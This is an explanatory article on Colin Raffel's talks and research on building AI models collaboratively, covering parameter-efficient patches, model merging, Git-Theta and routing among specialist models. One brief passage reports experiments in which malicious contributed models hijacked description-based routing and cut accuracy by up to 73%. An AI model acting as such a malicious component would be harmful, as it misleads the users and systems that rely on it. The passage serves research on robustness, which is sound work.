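# Colin Raffel's talks and interviews on collaborative, open model development

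## What did Colin Raffel say was wrong with how models are built?

Colin Raffel is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on machine learning, the part of AI in which computers learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2021 he has argued in essays, talks and interviews that a large community should build and keep improving AI models, much as programmers around the world build open-source software. His proposal grew out of two complaints about how companies made and released models.

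Raffel came to machine learning because he wanted to write software for musicians, and some of the tools he had in mind needed it. He took a doctorate at Columbia University in 2016 and then joined Google Brain, at the time one of Google's AI research groups. There he helped create T5, a language model that treats every language task as turning one piece of text into another. On his CV, he is first among the paper's nine authors. T5 was made by a small team inside a very rich company, which is the way of building models that Raffel later criticised.

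In August 2020 Raffel became an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), as UNC Computer Science announced in *Raffel joins UNC CS faculty for fall 2020* (2020). He later took a second post as a researcher at Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share and download models and datasets. In July 2023 he moved to Toronto, and he explained why in *Everyone should have a voice in tech* (Toronto Life magazine, April 2025). He also became an associate research director at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the city. He still held the Toronto, Vector and Hugging Face posts in May 2026, when Davidson (2026) profiled him for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR in *De-risking and de-mystifying large-scale AI*.

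### Pre-trained models

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. They usually do this in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses a huge body of general data and takes most of the money and computing power. Developers then fine-tune the pre-trained model by training it further on a particular task, with far less data.

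A lab that wants to sort legal documents, for example, can fine-tune someone else's pre-trained model on a modest set of examples that people have labelled with the right answer. This usually works better than starting from random parameters, so people reuse pre-trained models widely. According to *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (Raffel, 2021), users had by then downloaded Google's language model BERT tens of millions of times from Hugging Face alone.

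### How programmers build open-source software

Raffel's essay of December 8, 2021 opens with a short account of how open-source projects run, which readers need in order to follow his comparison. The code sits in a repository, a main copy that everyone treats as authoritative. Version control software records every change to it. Each change is a patch, which might fix one bug or add one feature.

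Anyone can write a patch. The contributor then submits a pull request to ask the project's maintainers to include it in the main copy. Automated tests check that the new code works and that programs relying on the old code will still work. Programmers call the second property backward compatibility. If the tests pass and the maintainers want the change, they merge it into the project.

Two contributors may change the same lines. Version control can resolve some of these merge conflicts automatically, but if one person deleted a line that another edited, somebody has to choose which change to keep. Deeper disagreements can end in a fork, where the dissenters copy the whole repository and develop it their own way. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has dozens of such descendants, including the popular Ubuntu.

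Most users are not interested in each small change, so projects bundle changes into numbered releases. Under the usual convention, going from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 means bug fixes, going to 1.1.0 means new features that break nothing, and going to 2.0.0 means users may need to rewrite their existing programs. Package managers install the new version, along with any other software it depends on.

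### The two complaints of 2021

Raffel's first complaint was that most researchers had no say in how popular models were designed. Pre-training costs so much that small teams inside rich corporations had made most of these models. He illustrated the cost with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, estimated that training it would cost about $4.6 million.

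That number reflects costs at the time. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a later version of the essay for the magazine Communications of the ACM, gives only "millions of dollars". By December 2024, Tam, Li and colleagues put the computing cost of a high-performing language model at hundreds of millions in *LLM Merging*, which describes a competition Raffel helped organise. The original number was an estimate for one model and the 2024 figure a general remark about the best ones, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the barrier he pointed to in 2021 had plainly not come down for anyone who wanted to train a leading model from scratch.

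His second complaint, which would stand even if pre-training were cheap, was that developers released a model and then left it unchanged. Users kept the same parameters until somebody released a better model, and there was no standard method for updating the old one. Updates could improve the model's performance, correct biases and bad behaviour, and make it useful for new problems.

To show how odd this is, Raffel asked readers to imagine that the widely used programming language Python had never been updated after its first release. It would have no true-or-false variables, no sets, no support for Unicode (the standard that lets computers handle the world's writing systems), and none of the thousands of later bug fixes, most of which came from its community of developers. Programmers would have had to live with these gaps until someone with enough money wrote a different language.

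The comparison shows well what users lose when a shared tool stops improving, but it is weaker as evidence that models could improve the way Python did. Open-source work depends on small, separate patches. Programmers can change code a few lines at a time, but ordinary training alters every parameter in a model at every step, so it does not naturally produce such patches. Raffel acknowledged this and treated building the missing tools as a research programme. He objected to replacement being the only way to improve a model, but not to replacement itself. In the numbering system he sketched for models, a major release could discard all the old parameters.

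Either problem can occur without the other. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* mentions two models that communities had already built, SahajBERT and BLOOM, the second by a research collaboration called BigScience. Both showed that people wanted to build models together, but neither project had mature tools for continual improvement. A community can therefore train a model and then never update it, just as a company might. A company can also revise its model every month without letting outsiders contribute.

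By 2023 the first complaint had shifted somewhat from money to control. The 2021 essay focused on cost and the researchers it shut out. The abstract that Fu (2023) circulated before a Stanford seminar, in *MLSys Seminar Episode 72*, describes a rich research group that "unilaterally decides" how to build, train and release a model. The abstract for Raffel's Princeton talk, *Collaborative, Communal, & Continual Machine Learning* (Raffel, 2023), uses nearly the same words. The essay had already closed with a hope of shifting power away from large corporations, a theme that grew in his later interviews.

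### ChatGPT and the question of who decides

Raffel made the point about control most directly in an interview, Analytics India Magazine's *Colin Raffel*. The article is undated, but the best guess is early 2023. It treats ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022, as recent, and it places Raffel at UNC, which he left in July 2023. It also describes ChatGPT as running on GPT-3.5 and never mentions GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

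Raffel told the magazine that smart, well-funded people working behind closed doors can make great things, but that open development by a huge community is "just a more effective and equitable mode of development". Whether it is more equitable depends mostly on what one thinks people are owed when a technology affects them. Its effectiveness is a factual question, and in the interview he offered little beyond his expectation that a large community would make faster progress than one company and better understand a model's abilities and limits. The precedent of open-source software gives that expectation some support, but at the time there was no continually updated community model to compare with OpenAI's.

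ChatGPT also complicated his second complaint, because OpenAI might well be improving it all the time. Raffel worried that outsiders could not tell whether it was, and he did not want companies like OpenAI to decide how a model should change. A company that updates its model in private deals with the frozen-Python problem but not the other one.

Raffel called ChatGPT exciting because it let everyone use the technology, though researchers already knew of comparable models that companies had kept private or released only in limited ways. He compared it to Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Similar technology had existed privately, he said, and once the public could use it, people built remarkable applications and some worrying ones. The article does not discuss how a community project would deal with misuse.

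The magazine also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can match people at all intellectual tasks. Raffel agreed that such a system would cover most of the problems that machine learning tackles, but said the idea "misses the point a little bit". He said there will always be tasks that a computer could do faster and better than a person but that we would not want, trust or need it to do. He cared more about finding the problems that humans cannot solve, and about automating as many tasks as possible. These aims are a little at odds with his remark about tasks we would not give to computers, and the interview does not resolve the tension. His answers do suggest that matching humans at everything was never his measure of progress, which fits with his later interest in collections of specialist models.

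### Downloadable, reproducible, improvable

A company that releases its AI model usually still hasn't done what Raffel asked. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. BERT is one, and it was also one of Raffel's examples of the problem. Millions of users could fine-tune their own copies, but they had no established way to contribute improvements to the copy everyone else downloaded.

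Some developers go further and publish the training data and code as well. In *The OLMo Cookbook*, a talk about the Allen Institute for AI's language models, Lo said that even open models often come without their training data or the recipes needed to reproduce them. The institute's OLMo project aims to be "fully open" by releasing these too. Other researchers can then study how the data shaped the model and, if they can afford the computing, retrain it themselves. But the developer may still decide alone what goes into the next release.

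A community-built model needs a way for independent contributors to change the shared version. They propose changes, somebody tests them, and maintainers accept the good ones. Contributors need access to the parameters for this, so the model has to be open-weight, at least in practice. But releasing the parameters doesn't provide the tests, the maintainers or a way to combine many people's work. Raffel set out to develop these. Open training data played little part in the 2021 essay and became part of his argument later.

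### The talks, 2021 to 2026

The list of talks on Raffel's website is the best guide to how he spread the argument. The version from about mid-2024 runs up to 2023. Until 2020 his lectures on language models were largely about T5 and transfer learning, the practice of reusing a pre-trained model on new tasks. Some of the titles show doubts. A 2020 lecture was on the good, the bad and the ugly of large language models, and a 2021 keynote was on how and why researchers should, or shouldn't, scale up machine learning. That year he also gave "A call to build models like we build open-source software" at Cornell, Georgia Tech, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The essay came out on December 8, so he had probably presented the argument to some of these audiences before publishing it.

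In 2022 the talk became "Building Machine Learning Models Like Open-Source Software", and Raffel lists eight venues for it, from the Microsoft Research Summit to the Korea AI Summit. Most entries give only a title, a place and a year, and the years are not always exact. He lists the Stanford MLSys seminar under 2022, but it took place on February 8, 2023, according to Fu's announcement.

Steven Kolawole, not Raffel, gave the talk "Open Science: Building Models Like We Build Open-Source Software" at the EuroPython conference on July 14, 2022. It is easy to mistake for one of Raffel's talks because its description repeats sentences from his essay almost word for word (Kolawole, 2022). The talk is a sign that the idea had spread, but it is not a record of anything Raffel said.

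Raffel's Princeton talk on March 20, 2023 was still about building models the way programmers build software, but included more of his group's own results. Later that year, he changed the title and emphasis. *Build an Ecosystem, Not a Monolith* (Raffel, 2023), given at Stanford on September 28, argued for many specialist models instead of one general one. He lists six venues for that lecture in 2023, and the Vector Institute's *Build an Ecosystem, Not a Monolith* (2024) adds another, on January 12, 2024.

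There is less on record after that, and the events that can be dated are technical ones he ran with colleagues. The merging competition took place on December 15, 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main annual conferences. In *Modular, Collaborative and Decentralized Deep Learning*, Douillard, Liu and colleagues announced a workshop for April 26, 2025, with Raffel among the organisers. A tutorial on combining the parameters of several trained models into one, *Model Merging* (Ciccone, Ehghaghi and Raffel, 2025), followed on December 2, 2025. Raffel taught the practical part, which covered the available methods and how to evaluate them.

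Interviews are even scarcer. Cohere Labs' *Fireside Chat*, an undated podcast from his UNC years, covers his path into research and the role of a professor. Almost the only sources for his wider views after January 2024 are the Toronto Life piece of April 2025 and Davidson's profile of May 2026, in which he said his worries about AI had broadened.

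## How would a community keep one model up to date?

In the 2021 essay, Raffel proposed that a community should maintain a model's parameters and architecture (the way its parts fit together) as programmers maintain the code in a repository. He borrowed five of their practices: patches, merging, automated tests, version numbers and reusable packages. His group had released methods for patches and merging a month earlier, but the other three were mostly sketches.

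### Small patches

Ordinary training changes every parameter. The standard method, gradient descent, runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the errors, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process many times. Anyone who wants to share the result has to send every parameter, even if the aim was to fix one small fault. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) gave the size of a fine-tuned copy of BERT as around 500 megabytes, and Hugging Face already hosted thousands of them.

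Their alternative was to choose a small set of parameters before fine-tuning and train only those. They chose the parameters with the most Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter affects the model's output. To estimate it, they ran labelled examples through the model and calculated how sharply the logarithm of the right answer's probability changed with each parameter. They then squared these values and averaged them over the examples. They needed only 32 examples to get the best results.

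The main test used a 330-million-parameter version of BERT on a standard set of language tasks. Updating 0.5% of the parameters gave an average score of 82.6, against 82.5 for updating all of them. Picking the 0.5% at random lowered the score to 76.8, so it matters a good deal which parameters a contributor trains. A patch must also record the position of each changed parameter, which roughly doubles its size, but the patch would still be only about 1% of the size of the full model.

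The method worked much less well for training a model from scratch. An image classifier that could change only the same 0.5% of its parameters throughout training reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. Choosing a new set of parameters after each pass through the data raised accuracy to 90.5%. Small patches therefore suit adjustments to a model that has already learned a lot, but there is less reason to expect them to work for early training.

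The approach has also worked on newer language models. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026), training only the 0.1% of parameters with the highest Fisher information gave about 85% of the improvement that full training gave on a set of maths problems. Training the top 5% gave 99%.

Raffel listed other kinds of patch. A contributor could add an adapter, a small set of new parameters that fits the model to a task while the original parameters stay fixed. If a model looks up facts in an outside collection of text, a contributor could update it by editing that text.

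### Merging two people's work

Merge conflicts are normal with models, because two people who fine-tune the same model in the usual way will both change nearly all of its parameters. The simplest way to combine their work is to average the two values of each parameter, but this can make the model worse when they trained on different kinds of data.

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, gave more say to the model in which a parameter matters more. For each parameter they calculated:

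merged value = sum of (weight × Fisher × parameter) ÷ sum of (weight × Fisher)

The sums run over the models to be merged. Each model's weight is a single number, which the person merging them sets according to how much that model should count overall.

Suppose a parameter has the value 1 in one model, with Fisher information of 9, and the value 3 in another, with Fisher information of 1. If the two models are weighted equally, the merged value is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ (9 + 1) = 1.2, whereas a plain average would give 2. The merged value stays closer to the first model's value because that model's output is nine times as sensitive to this parameter. Multiplying each model's Fisher information by the square of the distance its parameter has moved gives an estimate of the disturbance to that model. The total disturbance is 10 at a value of 2 and 3.6 at 1.2, which is the lowest possible. If the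 Fisher values were all the same, the formula would give the plain average.

For one experiment, Matena and Raffel downloaded BERT models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face, five for each of three tasks. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three. It also did about as well as running all five models and averaging their predictions, with a fifth of the computation. This is encouraging for a community project because the contributors had not coordinated, though the five models in each group had all been trained on the same task.

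Combining models with different skills gave more mixed results. A model for judging whether one sentence follows from another always improved when merged with a model trained on another task, but ordinary further training with the most helpful of those tasks improved it more than merging did. On one of three tests with scientific text, plain averaging slightly beat Fisher merging. Fisher merging needed about a sixth of the computing that fine-tuning did, and plain averaging needed far less still.

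Matena and Raffel merged only models with the same architecture and starting parameters. A community could meet this condition by having everyone start from the same release, but it could not simply average work built on version 1 into a version 2 trained from scratch. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) later weighted the average with a substitute for Fisher information, calculated from numbers that training already produces. The substitute merged models considerably better than Fisher information did, though it could do worse on models that had not finished training.

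### Deciding what to accept

Raffel thought the natural equivalent of a software project's automated tests would be fine-tuning the pre-trained model on tasks people care about and measuring the results. But he noted that fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands of training steps per task, and that researchers usually judge a pre-trained model on dozens of tasks. The project might have to pay for all of this training every time somebody proposed a change.

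Raffel suggested two ways to reduce the work of testing a new version. Maintainers who had already fine-tuned the old version for a task might reuse that work by merging the old update into the new version or attaching the old adapter to it. Or the community could train the shared model to do many tasks directly, so that testing it would only require running it. In 2021, such models often did worse than models trained for a single task.

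Reusing old updates was still largely a hope, without an established method. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) noted that a small update can perform poorly if the parameters underneath it have changed since it was trained. A test that reused an old adapter might therefore reject a good contribution because the adapter no longer worked with the changed parameters.

Even if tests were free, the maintainers would have to decide what counts as passing. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Raffel quoted the software researcher Christian Kästner's point that the challenge is to judge whether a model is "acceptable", not whether it is "correct". A useful translation model will still make some mistakes, whereas a program that sorts names has a bug if it ever gets the order wrong. Raffel argued that projects should specify what their model is for and what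 its limits are, so that contributors know which changes are welcome. He also wanted the tests to include checks for bias against particular groups, which an average score can hide.

### Version numbers and modules

Raffel adapted the three-part version numbers of software to models. Going from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 would mean that only parameters had changed, perhaps just a few, with no significant loss on the tasks the model supports. Version 1.1.0 might change the architecture but keep most of the parameters. Version 2.0.0 could replace everything, as long as the new model served the same uses.

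Backward compatibility would mean that the updated model still performs well on its intended tasks and still accepts the same kinds of input. An image model that could no longer handle depth information, for example, would not be backward compatible. This is a weaker guarantee than programmers are used to, because it does not cover tasks outside the tests, and a model can keep the same score on a tested task while getting different questions wrong.

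The last practice he borrowed was the reusable package. Raffel imagined a core model for understanding language to which people could attach separate modules for reading a new language, looking things up in Wikipedia and writing text. Each module would list the versions of the core it worked with. Such reuse was rare in machine learning at the time, and he offered it as a possibility that would depend on stable, backward-compatible models.

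### The story of CLAMP

The essay ends with an invented example, the Community LAnguage Model Project, or CLAMP. Researchers at the fictional Salban University have little computing power, so they train a language model only until it does reasonably well on a few tasks. They set up a suite of tests and release the model as version 1.0.0.

A group at the University of Ducksville uses its computing cluster to train the model further, changing only a few parameters so that the update is easy to send. The maintainers check it quickly by reusing an earlier fine-tuning run. Meanwhile, the Fidmor Foundation has also been training the model. The maintainers merge the two updates and release version 1.0.1.

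Researchers at NetWatch then discover that language models can perform poorly on English written by non-native speakers. They write a test for this, and the maintainers add it to the suite. When the Chakraborty Institute offers a way to shrink the model, the smaller version does worse on NetWatch's test, and the maintainers reject it.

CLAMP has so far been trained only on English. Students at Beinan University work out how to add modules for other languages, which leads to version 1.1.0. The Autocode Initiative builds a module for computer code, but the maintainers decide that code is outside the project's scope, so Autocode forks CLAMP and maintains its own model for analysing code. A few years later, researchers at the Universidade de Iguape invent a much better and more efficient architecture. The Saetang Foundation donates the money to train a new model from scratch, and the maintainers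 release it as version 2.0.0.

NetWatch's part in the story is the best argument for the scheme. An outside group notices a fault that the original developers missed, and its test then protects users from a later change. The ending is less reassuring about funding, because the community can make small improvements with its members' own resources but depends on a charitable donor for the major release.

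### Git-Theta

By 2023 Raffel's group had built a version control tool for such a project. Git is the version control program that most professional programmers use. Git LFS, its extension for large files, can store models, but it treats each one as a single block of data, so it stores another complete copy when a contributor changes one parameter. It also cannot merge two versions of a model.

Git-Theta, also an extension to Git, divides a model into groups of parameters, such as the table of numbers in one layer, and stores only the groups that have changed. If a contributor uses a method that makes small updates, Git-Theta stores only the information needed to rebuild the change. It can also list which groups differ between two versions. When two contributors have changed the same group, the user chooses from a menu whether to keep one version, keep the other, go back to the version before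 both changes, or average the two. Kandpal and colleagues left Fisher merging for future work.

Raffel and his coauthors tested Git-Theta on T0 3B, a descendant of his earlier model T5. They saved the original model, fine-tuned it with a small update, fully fine-tuned two versions in parallel, averaged those two, and removed some parameters the model no longer needed. The small update took up 0.27 gigabytes in Git-Theta and 11.4 in Git LFS. Git-Theta used 41.5 gigabytes over all six steps.

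The paper's total for Git LFS is 57.0 gigabytes, which would make the saving 27%, but its six entries of 11.4 gigabytes add up to 68.4, which would make the saving 39%. Either way, most of the saving came from the small update and the final removal. The full fine-tuned versions still took more than 10 gigabytes each, and were smaller than in Git LFS only because Git-Theta compresses its files. A project would save a lot of space only if most contributors sent small updates, which Kandpal and colleagues expected them to do.

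Git-Theta was also slower, taking over 14 minutes to add the original model, compared with about two and a half for Git LFS. The merge was useful, since the averaged model did better than before on one of the tasks. But a single research team played all the contributors, so the experiment could not show whether strangers would work together this way. In the abstract for his Princeton talk in March 2023, Raffel called the group's work on merging, patches, modules and version control "preliminary".

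### BigScience and the cost of taking part

The closest thing to a real CLAMP was BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. Raffel was one of its many authors. BigScience's planning document describes working groups that would create a dataset and a model together, using several million hours of processor time on a supercomputer. In *BigScience* (2022), participants looked back on the difficulties of research on this scale, including the diversity of the people and the range of tasks they had to do.

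Raffel spoke at Stanford in 2022 on "Building Better Language Models: Insights from BigScience". He also gave a talk at a Microsoft Research workshop on progress "Towards the First Community-Built and Continually-Improved Model". His list of talks gives only their titles, but the second suggests he thought no model was yet both community-built and continually improved.

BLOOM's builders lacked mature tools, but even those would not have made the computing cheap. Anyone with a laptop can fix a bug in Python, while a useful contribution to a large model may need days on expensive chips. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) made this objection to open-source AI in general in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. They argued that models are unlike software because somebody has to pay to train them, refine them after pre-training and keep them running for users, and only a few organisations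 can afford it. They concluded that governments and other public institutions should fund the computing and help to run the models. BLOOM itself was trained on a French public supercomputer.

They also compared monthly downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025. Llama 3.1-8B, from Meta, had 6 million. Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, had 900,000, and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2-7B had 29,000. Downloads are a rough measure of use and are little evidence of why people chose one model over another, but the most popular open models came from rich companies.

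Raffel's group knew about the problem. *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, a 2023 slide deck by Kandpal and Raffel, showed training costs rising from $5 million in 2020 to $27 million in 2022. Their list of what a community would need no longer included testing contributions, as it had in the essay, but it now included a way for people without resources to train and run large models. For this they pointed to Petals, which Raffel had helped develop. It splits a model's layers among volunteers' computers and passes the work between them over the internet. Petals lets people use and fine-tune a model too big for any of their own machines, but somebody still has to pay for the pre-training.

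The published abstracts and slides do not include the audience's questions, so they don't show how Raffel answered such objections in person. There is video of his Stanford MLSys seminar, and *building ml models like open-source software*, a listing for Raffel, lists a 69-minute recording under the title he used at Cornell and elsewhere in 2021.

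## Why did he turn to collections of specialist models?

In 2021 Raffel wanted a community to improve one shared model, but two years later he proposed that it build thousands of small ones. He first gave the talk "Build an Ecosystem, Not a Monolith" at a Simons Institute workshop in Berkeley, California. The programme on the blog Nuit Blanche lists the talk for August 15, 2023. He told the audience that the usual way of building general-purpose AI was misguided, that his alternative might be too, and that most of the talk was speculative.

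People had begun to use models differently. The 2021 essay assumed that users would fine-tune a pre-trained model for each task, but by 2023 many simply typed a request to one large model that could attempt almost anything. A community that offered only a good starting point for fine-tuning would have had to compete with products that needed no training from the user. Raffel's old complaint still applied to those products, because a company that wanted a better one discarded its model and trained a bigger one. As an example, he cited a remark someone had made at the workshop the day before, that they just needed to wait for GPT-5.

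Raffel's alternative was a model ecosystem, a collection of perhaps hundreds of thousands of specialist models that a user could treat as one system. It would need routing, a way to automatically choose which specialists handle a request, and a way to combine specialists, since nobody is likely to have trained one for writing poems about astrophysics in the style of the rapper Tupac. He expected such a system to improve steadily as people added models, rather than in jumps whenever a company made a big investment.

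The change also eases a problem with the earlier plan. Contributors to one shared model have to agree on its parameters and purpose, which is why the Autocode Initiative in the CLAMP story had to fork the project to build a model for code. In an ecosystem of specialist models, the initiative could just add its own, but the system would then need a way to determine when to use it.

### The cost of a specialist

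Raffel's main evidence that specialist models could need little compute came from his own group's paper, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared two ways of using a few dozen labelled examples. One put the examples in the prompt of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so the model had to process them again for every prediction. The other used them once, to fine-tune T0, an 11-billion-parameter descendant of T5.

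On nine datasets that T0 had not seen in training, the fine-tuned model averaged 72.4%, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3. Each GPT-3 prediction also took over 1,000 times as much computing. When an audience member asked whether he should count the computing used for fine-tuning, Raffel answered that fine-tuning is done only once and takes about as much computing as 16 GPT-3 predictions.

The paper's own estimate is about 20. A typical task had 41 examples of 98 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and each new question with its possible answers came to 103 tokens. The estimates are:

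- Fine-tuning T0: 3 × 11 billion parameters × 1,000 steps × 8 examples × 103 tokens = 27 quadrillion operations
- One GPT-3 prediction: 2 × 175 billion parameters × (41 × 98 + 103) tokens = 1.4 quadrillion operations

The fine-tuned model therefore uses less compute overall from the 19th prediction onward. GPT-3 is about 16 times the size of T0, so Raffel may have mixed up the two numbers.

The comparison is less favourable if the GPT-3 user stores the results of processing the examples and reuses them, which Liu and colleagues estimated would cut GPT-3's computation about 41-fold. By the same arithmetic, the break-even point rises to roughly 800 predictions, which is still few for a business that sorts thousands of documents a day.

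T0 also scored 66.9% without any examples, about the same as GPT-3 scored with them. Developers had already trained T0 on many tasks at once, so it was a small general-purpose model before anyone specialised it. Fine-tuning added 5.5 points, but much of the saving came from starting with a smaller model that was already good at this kind of task.

Raffel said in 2023 that the GPT-3 comparison was already badly out of date, and noted that the tests were dull academic ones, not open-ended conversation. He added newer results from Google's PaLM 2 paper. Fine-tuned specialists still held the record on two datasets, but PaLM 2 narrowly beat Google Translate, a specialist, at translation.

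### Adapters and routing

Specialists do not have to be complete models. The fine-tuned T0 used a kind of adapter called (IA)³, which multiplies some of the numbers passing between a model's layers by learned factors. Fine-tuning changes only these factors, which start at 1 so that the model initially behaves as before. They take up 4.2 megabytes per task, so adapters for 10,000 tasks would need about as much space as T0 itself.

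The most popular kind of adapter is LoRA, which keeps each large table of parameters fixed and adds the product of two thin tables to it. A large table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables 16 numbers wide together contain about 131,000.

Raffel had less evidence for routing. He described research that represented each dataset as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar tasks, such as recognising different species. A system might match a request to a specialist in the same way. One questioner asked why he didn't just describe the task in words. Raffel said he would like to be able to compare written instructions, datasets and models directly, so that a description would lead to the right model. The questioner also doubted that tasks combine as neatly as sums of numbers. Raffel answered that the ecosystem didn't require this, but that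 trained models often happened to behave that way.

*Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then introduced his group's routing method, PHATGOOSE. A contributor trains a LoRA adapter as usual, freezes it, and trains a gate at each place where the adapter acts for another 100 steps. Each gate is a list of numbers trained to identify the inputs for which the adapter is useful. Contributors share their adapters and gates but can keep their data private.

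When a request arrives, PHATGOOSE compares each token with all the gates at every layer and sends it through the two adapters whose gates match best, giving more weight to the better match. Different words in a sentence can therefore use different specialists, and one word can use several as it passes through the layers.

PHATGOOSE averaged 56.9% on new tasks, using 36 specialists built on a 3-billion-parameter version of T5. A single model trained on all 36 datasets together scored 51.6%. This was the best support so far for Raffel's idea, because separately trained parts had beaten a model trained on all the data. Always using the best single specialist for each dataset, which nobody could know in advance, would have given 57.2%. On a harder set of tests, PHATGOOSE and the jointly trained model tied at 34.9%.

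Muqeeth and colleagues then increased the collection to 166 specialists. The score on the harder tests rose slightly, to 35.6%, but on another set it fell from 37.3% to 35.2%. Scores tended to rise on reasoning tasks and fall on tasks that needed particular knowledge. Raffel had expected an ecosystem to improve as people added to it, but a collection more than four times the size was no better overall. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (2024), a review of such methods, also classes PHATGOOSE as needing custom training, so PHATGOOSE could not directly use the thousands of adapters that people had uploaded without gates.

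Another group had the same difficulty in a larger test. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, asked 236 researchers for models they had trained and received 61. They tested 14 ways of combining up to 32 of these models on 15 tasks. The best combinations beat models built by a single organisation by up to 15.42%, including some with more parameters than the 32 contributed models combined.

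But the methods that only chose among models did not reliably improve as the collection grew, and sometimes got worse. In one of them, a language model read descriptions of the specialists and picked one, much as the questioner had suggested in 2023. The three best methods all trained the contributed models further. This takes more work than the process Raffel described, in which someone simply adds a specialist and the router finds it.

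Feng and colleagues mostly compared their systems with open models from around 2024, because half of the contributed models were at least that old. Their results are good evidence that many small models can beat a large one of the same generation, but not that they could match the best models of 2026. Some of the combinations also cost more to run than a single call to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest comparison model, so not all of them support Raffel's argument about efficiency.

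Another audience member suggested that specialists were brittle and easier to attack. Raffel thought this was hard to measure, since people had also found ways to trick large general models, and said it would be interesting to know whether a whole ecosystem was more or less brittle. The 2026 experiments give a partial answer. When two of eight models were malicious, routing by written descriptions lost up to 73% of its accuracy because it sent most requests to a malicious model. Methods that combined the whole group had no comparable drop, so the danger seems to depend heavily on how the system uses its specialists.

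### Adding and merging task vectors

Some requests need several skills. Raffel's example was asking how long a penny would take to fall from the top of the Empire State Building, which requires some physics, some arithmetic and knowing the building's height. If separate specialist models have these skills, merging could combine those models into one. He described his group's Fisher merging and two other methods.

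The simplest way to combine specialist models uses task vectors. To get one, researchers fine-tune a model and subtract its original parameters from the new ones. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0, ends at 2.5 after training on translation, and ends at 1.9 after training on summaries. The changes are +0.5 and −0.1, and adding both to the original value gives 2.4. Doing this for every parameter produces a model that can do both tasks reasonably well without more training. Researchers also fine-tuned a model on toxic text, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and got a model that wrote less toxic text.

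Adding task vectors can also cancel useful changes, and Raffel's group developed TIES-Merging to reduce this. Suppose four specialists changed the same parameter by +0.6, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.01. TIES first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, so the +0.01 becomes zero. It then picks the dominant sign for each parameter, which here is positive. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, 0.6 and 0.4, and adds the result, +0.5, to the original value. A plain average of all four changes would be about +0.2. Raffel said his group had no good explanation of why the method worked. In the results he showed, merging two or three specialists barely reduced performance.

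When asked how merging compared with training one model on all the data combined, Raffel said it usually did slightly worse. An organisation that has all the data could therefore get a better model by training on it jointly, so merging would mainly suit people who could not or would not share their data.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, with Raffel among them, started from an older method called RegMean. For each layer, RegMean looks for merged parameters that give outputs as close as possible to those of every specialist on its own kind of data. The solution is a weighted average:

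merged layer = sum of (specialist's layer × C) ÷ sum of C

C is a table that describes the inputs the layer normally receives for that specialist's task. Dividing by the sum means multiplying by its inverse. Calculating C requires some of the specialist's data, but people who upload models rarely include it.

The new method, ACTMat, estimates C from the task vector. Each step of training changes a layer by an amount that depends on the inputs it received, so the total change contains information about those inputs. ACTMat takes the table of total changes to the layer, multiplies it by a copy of itself with the rows and columns swapped, and uses the result in place of C. This estimate is accurate only under certain conditions, but Hameed and colleagues found fairly small errors in the image model they checked.

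On seven language tasks, ACTMat reached 79.8% with a large version of T5, compared with 74.7% for TSV, the next best method that needed no data. The researchers also used ACTMat to merge three versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, trained separately for maths, code and following instructions. The merged model averaged 54.2%, about the same as using the right specialist for each test (54.1%). TSV did better on the OLMo models, averaging 55.1%, so Raffel slightly overstated the results in his newsletter, *Updates, April 2026* (Raffel, 2026), when he described ACTMat as better than all the other data-free methods his group had tried.

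Neither OLMo result includes a jointly trained model. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares merged and jointly trained models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks with simulated apps. The two did about equally well. But the results were too noisy to detect a difference of one or two tasks, and the specialists had all trained on parts of the same benchmark, which probably made them easier to merge.

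Raffel now seems to expect merging to work better than joint training in at least one setting: instruction tuning, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests. In *Updates, August 2026* (Raffel, 2026), he announced a delayed preprint that aims to show this "conclusively". A search of arXiv for papers since June 2026 did not find it. Until the experiments are public, the announcement is evidence only of how his view has changed.

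### Reusing adapters from strangers

Most of these experiments used specialists researchers had trained for the purpose, or at least carefully selected. Raffel's larger hope was to use models people had already made. In the 2023 talk, he counted about 4,500 adapters on Hugging Face and said such collections already supplied many of the specialists an ecosystem would need. By 2026, the site had hundreds of thousands of adapters.

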